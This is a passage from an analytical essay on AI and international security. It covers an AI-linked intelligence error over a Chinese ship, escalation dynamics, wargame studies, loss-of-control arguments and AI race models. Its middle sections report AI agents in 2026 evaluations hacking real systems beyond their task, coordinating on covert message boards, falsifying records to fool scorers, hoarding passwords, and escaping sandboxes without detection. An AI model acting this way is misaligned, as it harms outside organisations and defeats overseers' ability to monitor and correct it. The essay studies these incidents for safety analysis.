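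Officials offered no public explanation when the story appeared. The Pentagon and US Special Operations Command Pacific did not respond to CNN. *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), an AFP story in The Straits Times, reports that US Central Command, which runs American forces in the Middle East, did not immediately respond to questions either. CNN could not find out what the ship was really carrying. *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* (Feng, 2026), in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times, notes that CNN also could not establish whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system.

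It is hard to judge how close this came to war. In *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, Biddle (2026) argues that the incident could have led to human extinction, and that people who worry about rogue AI have neglected it because the chatbot was under direct human supervision. Biddle is right that supervision was not enough, but extinction would have required much more to go wrong after the boarding.

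An older case suggests that it might not have led to fighting. In 1993 the United States wrongly accused a Chinese ship, the *Yinhe*, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. American forces shadowed the ship for weeks, and an inspection in Saudi Arabia found no such chemicals. China protested angrily, but there was no fighting. Sending armed troops to board a ship without warning, in the middle of a war, would have been more dangerous than that inspection, because a frightened sailor or soldier might have fired.

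The *Yinhe* case also shows that intelligence agencies can make this kind of mistake without AI, though a chatbot makes it quicker and easier to make. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* also reports that, according to CNN's sources, comparable errors had happened before and the armed forces have no joint guidelines for catching AI mistakes when they select targets. If both claims are true, they are more worrying than the ship incident itself, because similar errors will keep happening and different offices will check for them to different standards.

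### Less time to decide

A cargo ship moves slowly, so officials had time to look again. A missile warning might give them only a few minutes, and Rendall and colleagues fear that an AI race would leave even less time.

The war with Iran shows how fast operations can already go. Olson (2026), in *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?*, cites a Wall Street Journal report that Central Command used Claude to assess intelligence, identify targets and simulate battles. The Debrief quotes a sworn statement by an administration official that AI "workflows" enabled American forces to strike 2,000 targets in 96 hours. The official was praising Grok, a model made by Elon Musk's company xAI, and presented the speed as an achievement. That pace is about one target every three minutes, day and night. If 20 teams shared the checking, each would have a little under an hour per target, and with five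 teams each would have less than 15 minutes.

AI could also give leaders more time to decide. Suppose a president has ten minutes to respond to a warning, and analysts need eight of them to work out what the sensors detected. If AI cuts the analysis to two minutes, the president has eight minutes to think instead of two. But this helps only if the president still has ten minutes in total. If rivals use AI to strike faster, or if commanders fear they will, much of the gain disappears, and letting software respond without human approval starts to look prudent.

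### Automated systems reacting to each other

Two programs can each work as designed and still produce a result that neither owner wants. In 2011 two booksellers on Amazon were using software to price the same biology textbook. One program set its price at about 0.998 times the other seller's. The other set its price at about 1.27 times the first's. Each round therefore multiplied both prices by

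0.998 × 1.27 ≈ 1.27.

At that rate a $50 book passes $1 million after 42 rounds. The real one reached more than $23 million before somebody noticed.

Armed forces could have the same problem. Suppose one side's software answers every attack with 1.5 times as much force, and the other side's answers with 0.8 times as much. Each exchange multiplies the force by 1.5 × 0.8 = 1.2, so after ten exchanges the fighting is about six times as intense, even though one side always uses less force than it has just received. The fighting escalates whenever the product of the two multipliers is greater than 1, and neither side knows the other's multiplier.

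Financial markets have spiralled faster than people could follow. On 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour. At the worst point, automated traders bought and sold more than 27,000 futures contracts in 14 seconds, mostly passing them back and forth among themselves. A five-second trading pause stopped the fall in the futures market. Paul Scharre has called the military equivalent a "flash war". It would be harder to stop, because nobody can halt both sides of a battle the way an exchange can halt all trading.

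A spiral of this kind seems most likely in cyber conflict, where software already attacks and defends faster than people can follow. It would be slower with ships and missiles, which take time to move and which governments have more reason to control tightly.

### Misreading a rival

Governments judge each other's intentions largely by what their forces do, and automation makes those actions harder to interpret. If a drone crosses a border, its owner may have sent it, or its navigation may have failed. A crewed aircraft can also stray across by mistake, but its pilot can answer the radio. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), a RAND report by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues, describes a wargame in which the speed of autonomous systems led to unintended escalation.

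Computers can also help a government persuade itself that an attack is coming. In the early 1980s the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, used a computer model with about 40,000 weighted inputs to compare Soviet and American power. Soviet leaders thought that if they fell too far behind, the United States might attack. KGB officers abroad also had orders to look for signs of war preparations, such as lights on late at night in government buildings. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer who was spying for Britain, said that many of these officers sent in alarming reports they did not believe. A modern AI system would be far better at finding patterns in such material, but if frightened officials supply the data and choose the question, its output could still appear to confirm their fears.

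Rendall and colleagues describe several other ways AI could misjudge a rival. A system that excels at some tasks may miss things that people grasp intuitively. They cite the strategist Kenneth Payne, who thinks a machine programmed to expect rational opponents might have made mistakes in the Cuban missile crisis that American and Soviet officials avoided. AI learns partly from human data, so it can absorb the biases of the governments that use it. An enemy can also deceive it. A third party could use AI to fake evidence during someone else's crisis.

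### Perrow and the limits of safeguards

The sociologist Charles Perrow explained in *Normal Accidents* (1984) why adding safeguards sometimes fails to prevent accidents. He was trying to understand disasters such as the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, in which several small faults combined in a way that confused the operators.

Perrow thought such accidents were most likely in systems that are both interactively complex and tightly coupled. In an interactively complex system, parts can affect each other in ways nobody planned or can easily see. In a tightly coupled system, one event quickly leads to the next, leaving little room to intervene. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so a problem in one department rarely disrupts the others. A dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple, so engineers can foresee most of the ways it might fail. A nuclear plant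 is both complex and tightly coupled. Perrow concluded that some accidents in such systems are inevitable, however good the safety devices are.

Adding a safety device to a system adds another part that can interact with the rest. Going from 10 parts to 12 raises the number of possible pairs from 45 to 66. In 1966 the Fermi reactor near Detroit partially melted down after a piece of metal, which its builders had added to make the reactor safer, came loose and blocked the flow of coolant.

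The political scientist Scott Sagan found similar problems in the history of nuclear weapons. During the Cold War, the United States kept a bomber flying near its early-warning radar at Thule in Greenland so that, if communications with the base failed, the crew could report whether it was still there. In January 1968, one of these bombers crashed a few miles from the base, carrying four nuclear weapons. If it had hit the radar and a bomb had exploded, American commanders would have lost contact with both the base and the plane that was supposed to prevent a false alarm, which would have looked very much like a Soviet attack.

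Extra checks also help less when they are not independent. If two reviewers each miss 10% of errors, and their mistakes are unrelated, together they miss 1%. But if the second reviewer trusts the first and therefore misses half of the errors the first one missed, together they miss 5%. Asking a second chatbot to check the first has a similar weakness if both learned from much the same data. Tian Feng, an AI industry researcher quoted in Global Times, recommends the old intelligence practice of comparing multiple sources. This works only if the sources are separate, which is harder to tell once a chatbot has combined them into one answer.

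*Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a RAND paper (Jackson, 2026), applies Perrow's theory to AI agents, which take actions on their own. Companies and governments are putting agents into systems that were already complex, and agents act fast, so Jackson thinks we should expect "normal AI accidents". Agents have already caused small accidents by wiping companies' code, leaking sensitive information and disrupting online services. In a 2026 Deloitte survey of firms that already use AI, only one in five said they had a mature way of governing autonomous agents.

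Jackson expects many incidents that cost millions to billions of dollars or more but fall well short of a national or global catastrophe. The failure of a power grid or payment system would be terrible for the people affected, but others could usually repair it. Such a failure would be more dangerous during an international crisis. If a faulty AI agent caused a blackout during a confrontation over Taiwan, for example, it might look like the opening cyberattack of a war.

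Perrow's theory is difficult to test because if a dangerous system goes decades without a disaster, his followers can always say it was lucky. Other researchers point to organisations that run complex, tightly coupled systems with remarkably few accidents, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control. They credit constant training, backup systems and a habit of reporting small errors. However, these organisations get daily practice, which nobody gets at handling a nuclear crisis. The absence of an accidental nuclear war so far is some evidence that the safeguards work, but the incidents of 1979 and 1983 make it hard to credit the safeguards alone.

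If Perrow is right, the most useful remedy is often more slack. The ship incident fits this view. Officials had enough time to go back to the original intelligence, so they could stop the operation without a better chatbot or more software.

### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have also put language models in charge of imaginary countries. Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues published an early experiment in 2024, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*. Eight copies of the same model each ran a country for 14 simulated days. Each day they chose from 27 actions, ranging from peace talks to nuclear attack, and another model described the consequences. The researchers tested five models in three scenarios: one that began peacefully, one with an invasion and one with a cyberattack.

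All five models escalated, often suddenly and in ways that were hard to predict. They tended to build up arms even when the simulation began peacefully. Nuclear attacks were rare. The most erratic model was a version of GPT-4 that had not gone through the usual training to be safe and helpful. These models are now very old, so the results are mainly useful as history.

Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) used the newer models GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. They played the leaders of two nuclear-armed states in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, and then chose a public signal and an action, which could differ to allow bluffing.

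At least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, but all-out nuclear war was rare. The models sometimes reduced the level of violence, but none chose to give in or withdraw, and they responded to threats more often by escalating than by complying. GPT-5.2 was cautious in games with no fixed end and won none of them, but when there was a deadline it became much more aggressive and won three-quarters of the time.

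Human players can also be reckless in wargames, so Max Lamparth and colleagues compared them with language models in *Human vs. Machine* (2024), though the models were older than Payne's. Teams drawn from 214 national security experts responded to a fictional crisis between the United States and China, and language models simulated the same teams. People and models broadly agreed on many choices, but they differed significantly on individual actions, and the models could be more aggressive. The models also barely responded to descriptions of the players. Telling a model that its team consisted of pacifists, or of aggressive sociopaths, made no significant difference.

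These games are useful for finding ways a model could fail. For example, a model that seems restrained may behave quite differently when it has a deadline. The games are much less useful for estimating how often this would happen in a real crisis. Players lose nothing when cities are destroyed in a game, and a rule that rewards holding more territory on the last turn gives them a reason to gamble near the end. Changing the instructions can also change the results. Payne's 21 games used only three models, so they are better evidence about those models than about AI in general.

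The experiments also have AI make the decisions, a job no government is known to have given it. Models mostly summarise intelligence and suggest options for people, who then decide. In the ship incident, the chatbot got a fact wrong and people escalated. As far as anyone has reported, it did not recommend a boarding. An experiment closer to that case would give human officers a mixture of true and false AI reports and measure how many they acted on.

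### Nuclear command and the human decision

Some governments have promised to keep humans in control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. In 2022 the United States promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Britain and France made similar commitments that year. In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over that decision.

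Rendall and colleagues doubt that every nuclear power would respect this limit. They think automation might appeal most to weaker states that are losing relative power, which have more reason to fear that an attack would kill their leaders before anyone could retaliate. In 2022, North Korea adopted a law that calls for an automatic nuclear strike if an attack endangers its command system. Officers could carry out such an order without AI, but the law shows why a government might want a machine to do it.

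The pledges are also hard to verify. Inspectors can count missiles, but no nuclear power is likely to let a rival examine its command software. A government could also change that software during a crisis.

Even a pledge that everyone kept would leave a large gap, because AI can help detect launches, combine intelligence and draw up options before a leader decides anything. A president who gives the order because of a false AI output is still a human in the loop. The American wording goes further than the agreement between Biden and Xi because it covers informing the decision as well as making it. But the analyst in the ship incident was also a human in the loop. To be useful, the human needs time, access to the original evidence, and the freedom to say no. Petrov was only partly free to say no, because his instructions were to report what the system showed.

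Shen Yi of Fudan University, whom Feng also quotes, suggests that China and the United States set up ways to stop technical failures from turning into security crises. Shen says they could do this without sharing core algorithms, military models or sensitive data. In the ship's case, even a phone call to Beijing might have helped, although an American commander who believed the report would have worried that the call would warn the smugglers.

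### Could AI prevent mistakes?

People make terrible mistakes without AI too. On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. Crew members believed that a fighter was descending towards them. The ship's computers had correctly tracked the aircraft as climbing, but under stress the crew misread or misreported the data. An AI assistant that clearly pointed out the discrepancy might have saved the plane.

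Rendall and colleagues, who oppose a race to superintelligence, accept that advanced AI might be less prone to the emotions and cognitive limits that distort human decisions. It could also provide information and help monitor arms control agreements. Better estimates of a rival's strength might prevent wars that begin with a misjudgment, as Russia's war with Japan did in 1904.

This case is strongest for narrow questions with clear answers, such as whether an aircraft is climbing or whether a flash on a satellite image is a missile. Engineers can test a system on many thousands of examples and measure how often it is wrong. The case is weaker for questions such as whether China is preparing to invade Taiwan, because there are few past cases to learn from and the people involved are trying to hide the answer. Two governments with different data and models might even become more certain of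 opposite conclusions.

Early warning may be the most promising use, provided the system only advises people and does not launch anything itself. A system that compared satellite images with radar and other sensors could have helped Petrov confirm more quickly that no missiles were coming. A country benefits when its rival gets better at recognising false alarms, even though it usually loses when its rival's weapons improve.

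## How could people lose control of advanced AI?

The argument that people could lose control of AI has four steps. First, developers train AI by rewarding a proxy for what they want. Second, a system can learn goals that earn those rewards but differ from what its developers intended. Third, gaining resources and avoiding being switched off help with almost any goal. Fourth, a capable enough system could prevent people from correcting it.

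AI systems already exploit flawed rewards, and in 2026 some sought passwords and information they had not been given. Nobody has yet reported a system that stopped its developers from shutting it down, so that final step toward losing control is still an extrapolation.

### Rewards and goals

Developers cannot measure everything they care about, so they reward something they can measure. About ten years ago, an AI trained on a boat-racing game was rewarded for its score, and it learned to collect the same targets over and over instead of finishing the race. It raised its score without racing well, which engineers call reward hacking. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a newer example, in which an agent told to recreate a piece of software found a previously unknown flaw in the testing system, used it to copy the original, and submitted the copy.

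Even with a perfect reward, an AI could learn the wrong goal, because different goals can produce the same behaviour during training. In a 2022 experiment, Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an AI on a video game in which a coin always lay at the far end of the level. When they moved the coin, the AI often ignored it and ran to the end. This kind of mistake is harder to spot in a language model, because a model that aims to be honest and one that aims to look honest to its examiners could both pass every test. Rendall and colleagues add that the leading models can often tell when they are being tested and sometimes change their behaviour.

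"Goal" here doesn't imply consciousness. A chess program pursues checkmate without feeling anything, and a more capable system could pursue a harmful goal in the same way.

Some philosophers hope that a superintelligence would work out what is right and do it. Rendall and colleagues reply that intelligent beings might not reach the same moral views, and that a system could know what was right and still not act on it.

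### Resources and shutdown

Suppose a company tells an AI system to run a port profitably for ten years. The system will fail if someone switches it off in the second year, so it has a reason to avoid that even if nobody gave it a survival instinct. Bengio, in *Implications of Artificial General Intelligence on National and International Security*, argues that the same is true of almost any long-term goal, including goals that people choose. Such a system could harm people as a side effect of pursuing its goal. Rendall and colleagues quote Stephen Hawking's comparison with a hydroelectric project that floods an anthill, though its builders have nothing against ants.

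The argument is weaker for short tasks. Controlling a power station next year would not help a model answer a question in the next five minutes. But Bengio points out that companies and armies have strong incentives to build systems that plan and act by themselves, and the argument applies best to those systems.

Bengio thinks, as do Rendall and colleagues, that a superintelligence could stop people from shutting it down by copying itself to other computers, persuading people to leave it running, or breaking into systems they depend on. It would still need people to run power stations and chip factories, so Bengio expects it to turn against them only once robots could do that work. People might therefore have to act early, while they could still win. This would put them in a security dilemma with the AI, in which each side might attack first out of fear of the other, even if both preferred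 to cooperate.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. Each agent had to work alone, without internet access, and exploit a flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of text. There were 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, some of which were impossible.

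Stuck agents found a way to leave each other messages on a shared system. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) counted about 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of those agents joined the attack. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory.

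Within hours, the agents had worked out how to generate the hidden text for any task, so they did not need Hugging Face to find it. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, because they had read a paper about the test and expected the scorer to reject answers obtained by cheating. OpenAI's scorer did not check for this, so the attack did not raise their scores. That makes it an unusually clear case of a system pursuing a reward in a way that harms other people.

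Many agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One paused for this reason, then went ahead when another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Others refused to take part, and OpenAI says a few took destructive action to stop the transfer of private data.

Agents had falsified parts of the record in about 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues examined. The falsifications they found involved small tests, and the agents reasoned about fooling the scorer, not people. But the same record could also have fooled a person reading it.

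Some agents dropped their own tasks and collected passwords and access that might be useful to the group, which is close to what the argument predicts about resources. The prediction about survival was less accurate. Several agents volunteered for experiments that could ruin their own runs, because the results would help the others. A system could still protect a shared project while treating each copy of itself as expendable, so an animal's fear of death is a poor model for self-preservation in AI.

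OpenAI missed several chances to stop this. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using an unauthorised message board. In early July, another team rebuilt the shared system after an outage and unknowingly deleted the messages, but the agents had a new board by 8 July. OpenAI's security monitoring raised the alarm on 19 July, six days after the last significant attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI then stopped the tests, isolated the main model involved and paused reinforcement learning on the models it planned to release.

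The agents ran without the safeguards OpenAI gives its public models. In a later test, the normal ChatGPT setup made a model more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure. OpenAI also found that its monitors, which check models' written reasoning, would have raised an alarm more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face, but nobody had applied them to these tests. This suggests that ordinary precautions could have prevented this incident, but researchers cited in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) doubt that better security alone will be enough as agents become more capable.

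Wijk and colleagues had only six days at OpenAI and could not run the main model themselves. They relied on AI to read most of the transcripts, and OpenAI chose the dates the transcripts covered and could remove confidential details. The transcripts are therefore better evidence of what the agents did that week than of how often agents behave this way.

### Claude on the open internet

Nine days after OpenAI admitted its part in the attack, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during tests. In September Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, which had happened in January. In each case the instructions said that Claude was in a simulation with no internet access, but a setup mistake had left it connected. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world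 systems during testing* (2026) notes that Anthropic, like OpenAI, had run its tests without the safeguards it uses on its public models.

Anthropic initially described these incidents as accidents in which a model attacked real computers because people had told it the computers were fake, but it later changed its mind about the worst case. In that case, Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software on a public site, and 15 outside systems installed it. The model then used passwords from one of them to get into a security company's database. Earlier, it had looked for money to pay for a phone number, which it needed to open an account.

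Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that all this was a simulation. To test this explanation, Anthropic restarted the run from several points and added clearer signs that the internet was real. The model accepted that real harm was more likely but mostly carried on, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Copies of the model that saw the same evidence without the earlier history were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. Anthropic concluded that the model had been interpreting evidence in whatever way let it continue.

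The other two cases Anthropic studied closely were milder. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target, and never checked whether it was allowed to. An internal research model stopped once it identified its target as real, but it usually kept attacking when Anthropic reran the test.

Anthropic found no attempt to hide anything, no cooperation between agents and no goal beyond the assigned task. It searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incident as serious. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 case, that model took severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for two newer models. The problem may be shrinking, though a simulation cannot prove how the newer models would act on the real internet. Anthropic has agreed to let METR investigate.

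The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI models, reported an incident of its own on 4 August. It involved models from both OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Moon's *OpenAI and Anthropic models went on a hacking spree* (2026). UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) says that agents "took sustained action against real people" that went beyond their task. The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access. It paused its riskiest tests, tightened its controls, and was ready to resume most of its work by October.

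All these models were taking tests that required them to hack, and most AI users never ask for anything similar. The incidents show that models will sometimes cross clear boundaries to finish a task, but not that they have lasting ambitions of their own.

### Harder to monitor

Developers can tolerate some bad behaviour if they catch it in time. They commonly use a second AI model to monitor an agent's actions and written reasoning. In May 2026, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues drew on 25 expert interviews in *Loss of Oversight* and warned that this kind of oversight was likely to erode. On 2 December 2026, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties this oversight depends on were weakening, "some faster than we anticipated".

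One test measured how hard a math problem a model could solve without writing down any working. Earlier models could solve problems that would take a strong competition student about six minutes, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve problems that would take such a student about 40 minutes. Monitoring a model's written reasoning reveals little if the model can do most of its thinking without writing it down.

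凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news article on the findings, reports that newer models are better at leaving a topic out of their written reasoning when told to, though they still struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. UK AISI tested this only with explicit instructions, so the results don't show how often models do it unprompted.

UK AISI also told models to break out of simulated sandboxes, the closed environments that limit what an agent can reach. The monitor saw their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts by Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. But Mythos 5.2, running without its usual safeguards, refused to try in 64% of runs. The share of all runs that ended in an undetected escape was therefore

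0.36 × 0.45 ≈ 16%.

The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated steps, so monitoring still works, especially in well-built sandboxes. But OpenAI's best evidence that it could have stopped the Hugging Face attack came from a monitor that reads written reasoning. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) gives reasons to expect such monitors to get worse.

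### What experts expect

In the 2023 survey that produced the 2047 forecast, Katja Grace and colleagues also asked AI researchers about catastrophe. Bengio cites their finding that, depending on how the question was worded, 37.8% to 51.4% of respondents saw at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. The median answer was 5% or 10%, again depending on the wording. Rendall and colleagues add that 40% of respondents saw at least a 50% chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043.

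Other estimates vary even more. In a forecasting tournament in 2022, the median AI specialist gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while forecasters with good records on other questions gave 0.38%. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, in 2024 put the chance at 10% to 20% within 30 years. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, has put it below 0.01%. All these estimates were made before the incidents of 2026.

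These probabilities are measures of confidence. A figure of 10% reflects how confident one person is, and a survey result reflects how confident the respondents are, which may depend partly on who chose to answer. Anyone can check a weather forecaster's 70% chance of rain by counting how often it rains on such days, but there are no past cases of superintelligence to check these estimates against.

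Disagreements about each step can also produce much larger disagreements about the result. Someone who thinks each of the four steps is 80% likely, given the ones before it, puts the chance of all four at 0.8^4, or about 41%. Someone who gives each step 30% puts it at about 0.8%. Two people could differ this much even if they had read the same report on Hugging Face and agreed about everything in it.

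### The sceptics' case

Some people doubt that AI will ever improve fast enough to escape human control. Thorstad, for example, argues that good ideas become harder to find as a field advances, and that computing hardware and other bottlenecks would slow an intelligence explosion.

This disagreement is partly about how much more work each doubling of AI capability takes than the last. Suppose AI doubles in capability in 12 months, and each doubling makes research twice as fast. If each doubling takes 1.5 times as much work as the last, the next will take 9 months and the one after that less than 7, so progress accelerates. If each takes three times as much work, the next will take 18 months and the one after that 27, so progress slows. Nobody knows which is closer to the truth for AI far more capable than today's.

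Slower progress would give people more chances to notice and fix problems, but would not guarantee that they did. OpenAI owned the system and could inspect it, yet took nearly two months to recognise what the message boards meant.

Sceptics can also argue that what the agents did in these tests falls far short of a takeover. Breaking into computers suits AI unusually well, because an agent can try thousands of things quickly and see at once whether they work. Taking over a country would mean controlling factories, power stations and soldiers while people fought back. The agents at Hugging Face sometimes got in each other's way, misunderstood their own scorer and never found the general-purpose trick they were looking for.

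I think this is the strongest objection to reading the incidents as rehearsals for a takeover.

It counts for less against the argument about future systems, which depends on abilities that today's models lack but developers are trying to build. Rendall and colleagues quote a 2023 review by Rose Hadshar, who found it hard to be extremely confident either that power-seeking AI poses a large existential risk or that it poses none. The evidence from 2026 makes the risk harder to dismiss but does not settle how large it is.

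### Why winning would not protect the winner

A superintelligence that escaped control would threaten every country, no matter who had built it or how careful the other countries had been. Bengio warns that one could emerge anywhere, through carelessness or deliberately, and that authoritarian governments may be worse at noticing and correcting their mistakes. OpenAI expects many other models, including free ones, to match the abilities of its July agents soon.

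Rivalry between states could also help an AI system escape. Rendall and colleagues cite Lukas Gloor's suggestion that the system could send copies of itself to weaker governments and promise them world domination. A government with little to lose might accept the offer.

Building superintelligence first therefore protects a country against its rivals but not against its own AI. If there were a 10% chance of losing control of superintelligence, whoever built it, winning the race would improve a country's position only in the other 90% of cases. If people lose control, the winner's citizens are no safer than anyone else's, which is why Bengio calls it "a race where everyone could lose".

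A government that expects to be more careful than its rival would have a safety reason to develop advanced AI first. For example, it might put the chance of losing control at 5% for its own project and 15% for the rival's. But the safety reason disappears if the government has to give up its extra caution to win.

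## Does competition for power make accidental disaster more likely?

How much caution a developer must give up to win depends on how close its rivals are, how much it minds losing to them, and how much time caution takes. Armstrong and colleagues model these factors in *Racing to the precipice*. Their model supports the common view that a race makes accidents more likely. It also suggests, less obviously, that teams often take bigger risks when they know how close their rivals are.

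### A model of the race

Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team's capability depends on luck, and each team chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The other teams' precautions make no difference, because nobody builds a second AI.

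A safe win is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival wins safely, the losing team gets 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the rival. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, and both know that the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can overtake it only by choosing a safety level below s − Δ, so overtaking is worth slightly less than s − Δ. Staying behind is worth s(1 − e), because the leader succeeds with probability s. The follower therefore stays behind as long as

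s(1 − e) ≥ s − Δ, which simplifies to s ≤ Δ ÷ e.

The leader can maintain a safety level equal to its lead divided by the enmity (Δ ÷ e), up to a maximum of 1, without being overtaken. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, its safety level is 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70%. With the same lead and an enmity of 0.5, its safety level rises to 0.6 and the chance of disaster falls to 40%. If the leader tried a safety level of 0.8 in the second case, the follower's payoff would be 0.4 for staying behind and almost 0.5 for overtaking, so it would cut its own precautions and win.

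This formula, from the paper, gives the safest position the leader can hold. A reckless follower can force the leader to accept less safety. If the follower in the second case had already chosen a safety level of 0.1, the leader would have to lower its own to 0.4 to stay ahead.

### Information and the number of teams

Armstrong and colleagues also calculate the average chance of disaster when teams know less about each other. The figures below follow from their formulas, assuming each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The largest possible gap in capability between two teams then equals the advantage a team would gain by dropping all its precautions.

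| What each team knows | Two teams, enmity 1 | Five teams, enmity 1 | Two teams, enmity 0.5 | Five teams, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's capability | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

These numbers are high because a team with no precautions is certain to cause a disaster. The comparisons between them are more useful. Lower enmity always helps. More teams usually make things worse, because the gap between the top two tends to be smaller. (There is an exception. If teams know only their own capability, and capability matters much more than risk-taking, extra teams can reduce the danger. Only weak teams gamble in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals.)

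In every column of the table, the race is safest when teams know nothing about their position. Such a team gains little by cutting a few precautions, because it is unlikely to be in a close race, but it adds risk in every case where it would have won anyway. A team that knows its rival is just behind has a much better reason to cut precautions. Once teams know their own capability, learning about their rivals makes the race safer in the table when enmity is 0.5, but more dangerous when enmity is high and capability matters more.

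### How much does safety cost?

The model has no units, but the lead can be read as a fraction of the extra time complete safety would take. If complete safety would take ten extra months and the leader is three months ahead, the lead is 0.3, as in the example, and with an enmity of 1 the chance of disaster is 70%. If complete safety would take only one extra month, the same leader could do all the safety work and still win.

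*Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues that safety work affects the race so little that it is unclear whether it helps or hurts America. Some safety work does improve the product, since customers don't want a coding agent that deletes their files. But nobody knows how long it would take to make a superintelligence safe, or whether anyone could do it. A company that can take today's precautions quickly might find that later ones would take years.

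Other assumptions are unrealistic too. Real teams can invest to improve their position, whereas in the model their position depends only on luck, so the model can't be used to decide whether a government should spend money on a bigger lead. Real companies also release many AI models, and can learn from a small accident before they cause a large one. This could make the race much safer than the table suggests, if the small accidents come first.

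The model also assumes that every team knows exactly how dangerous its AI is. Rendall and colleagues point out that even responsible developers will disagree about this, so the least cautious one may decide the outcome. Suppose ten teams each have an independent 10% chance of concluding that a dangerous system is safe. The chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%, even though none of them is trying to win a race. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI projects in 37 countries, several run by people who dismissed safety concerns.

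### Is it a prisoner's dilemma?

In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by breaking an agreement, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if they both kept it than if they both broke it. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) ask when the race to AGI has this structure.

In their model, two countries each choose a baseline pace or an accelerated one that gives less attention to risk. Exactly one of them gets AGI first. The winner receives A and the other country receives a smaller amount, B. If only one country accelerates, the slower one still has a chance x of winning, which is less than half. If either country accelerates, both pay a cost c for the added danger. The table gives country 1's expected payoff, and country 2's is the same with the roles swapped:

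| | Country 2 holds back | Country 2 accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| **Country 1 holds back** | (A + B) ÷ 2 | xA + (1 − x)B − c |
| **Country 1 accelerates** | (1 − x)A + xB − c | (A + B) ÷ 2 − c |

If country 2 accelerates, country 1 should too. It will pay c in either case, so it might as well have an even chance of winning. If country 2 holds back, country 1 gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) by accelerating and loses c. The race is therefore a prisoner's dilemma only if

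(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

Suppose A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.3. The gain from accelerating alone is then 0.2 × 80 = 16.

| What happens | Country's payoff if c = 10 | Country's payoff if c = 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 60 | 60 |
| It accelerates alone | 66 | 46 |
| Both accelerate | 50 | 30 |
| Only its rival accelerates | 34 | 14 |

When c is 10, each country does better by accelerating whatever the other does, so both accelerate and get 50 each. They would each have got 60 if neither had accelerated. When c is 30, a country does better by accelerating only if the other does too. Abraham and colleagues call this second case a coordination game.

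### The case for a trust dilemma

Katzke and Futerman call the same structure a trust dilemma, and argue that it is the right description of a race to superintelligence. Their own payoff table matches their definition only if you read the column player's payoff first. With the row player's first, it looks like this:

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| **Defect** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

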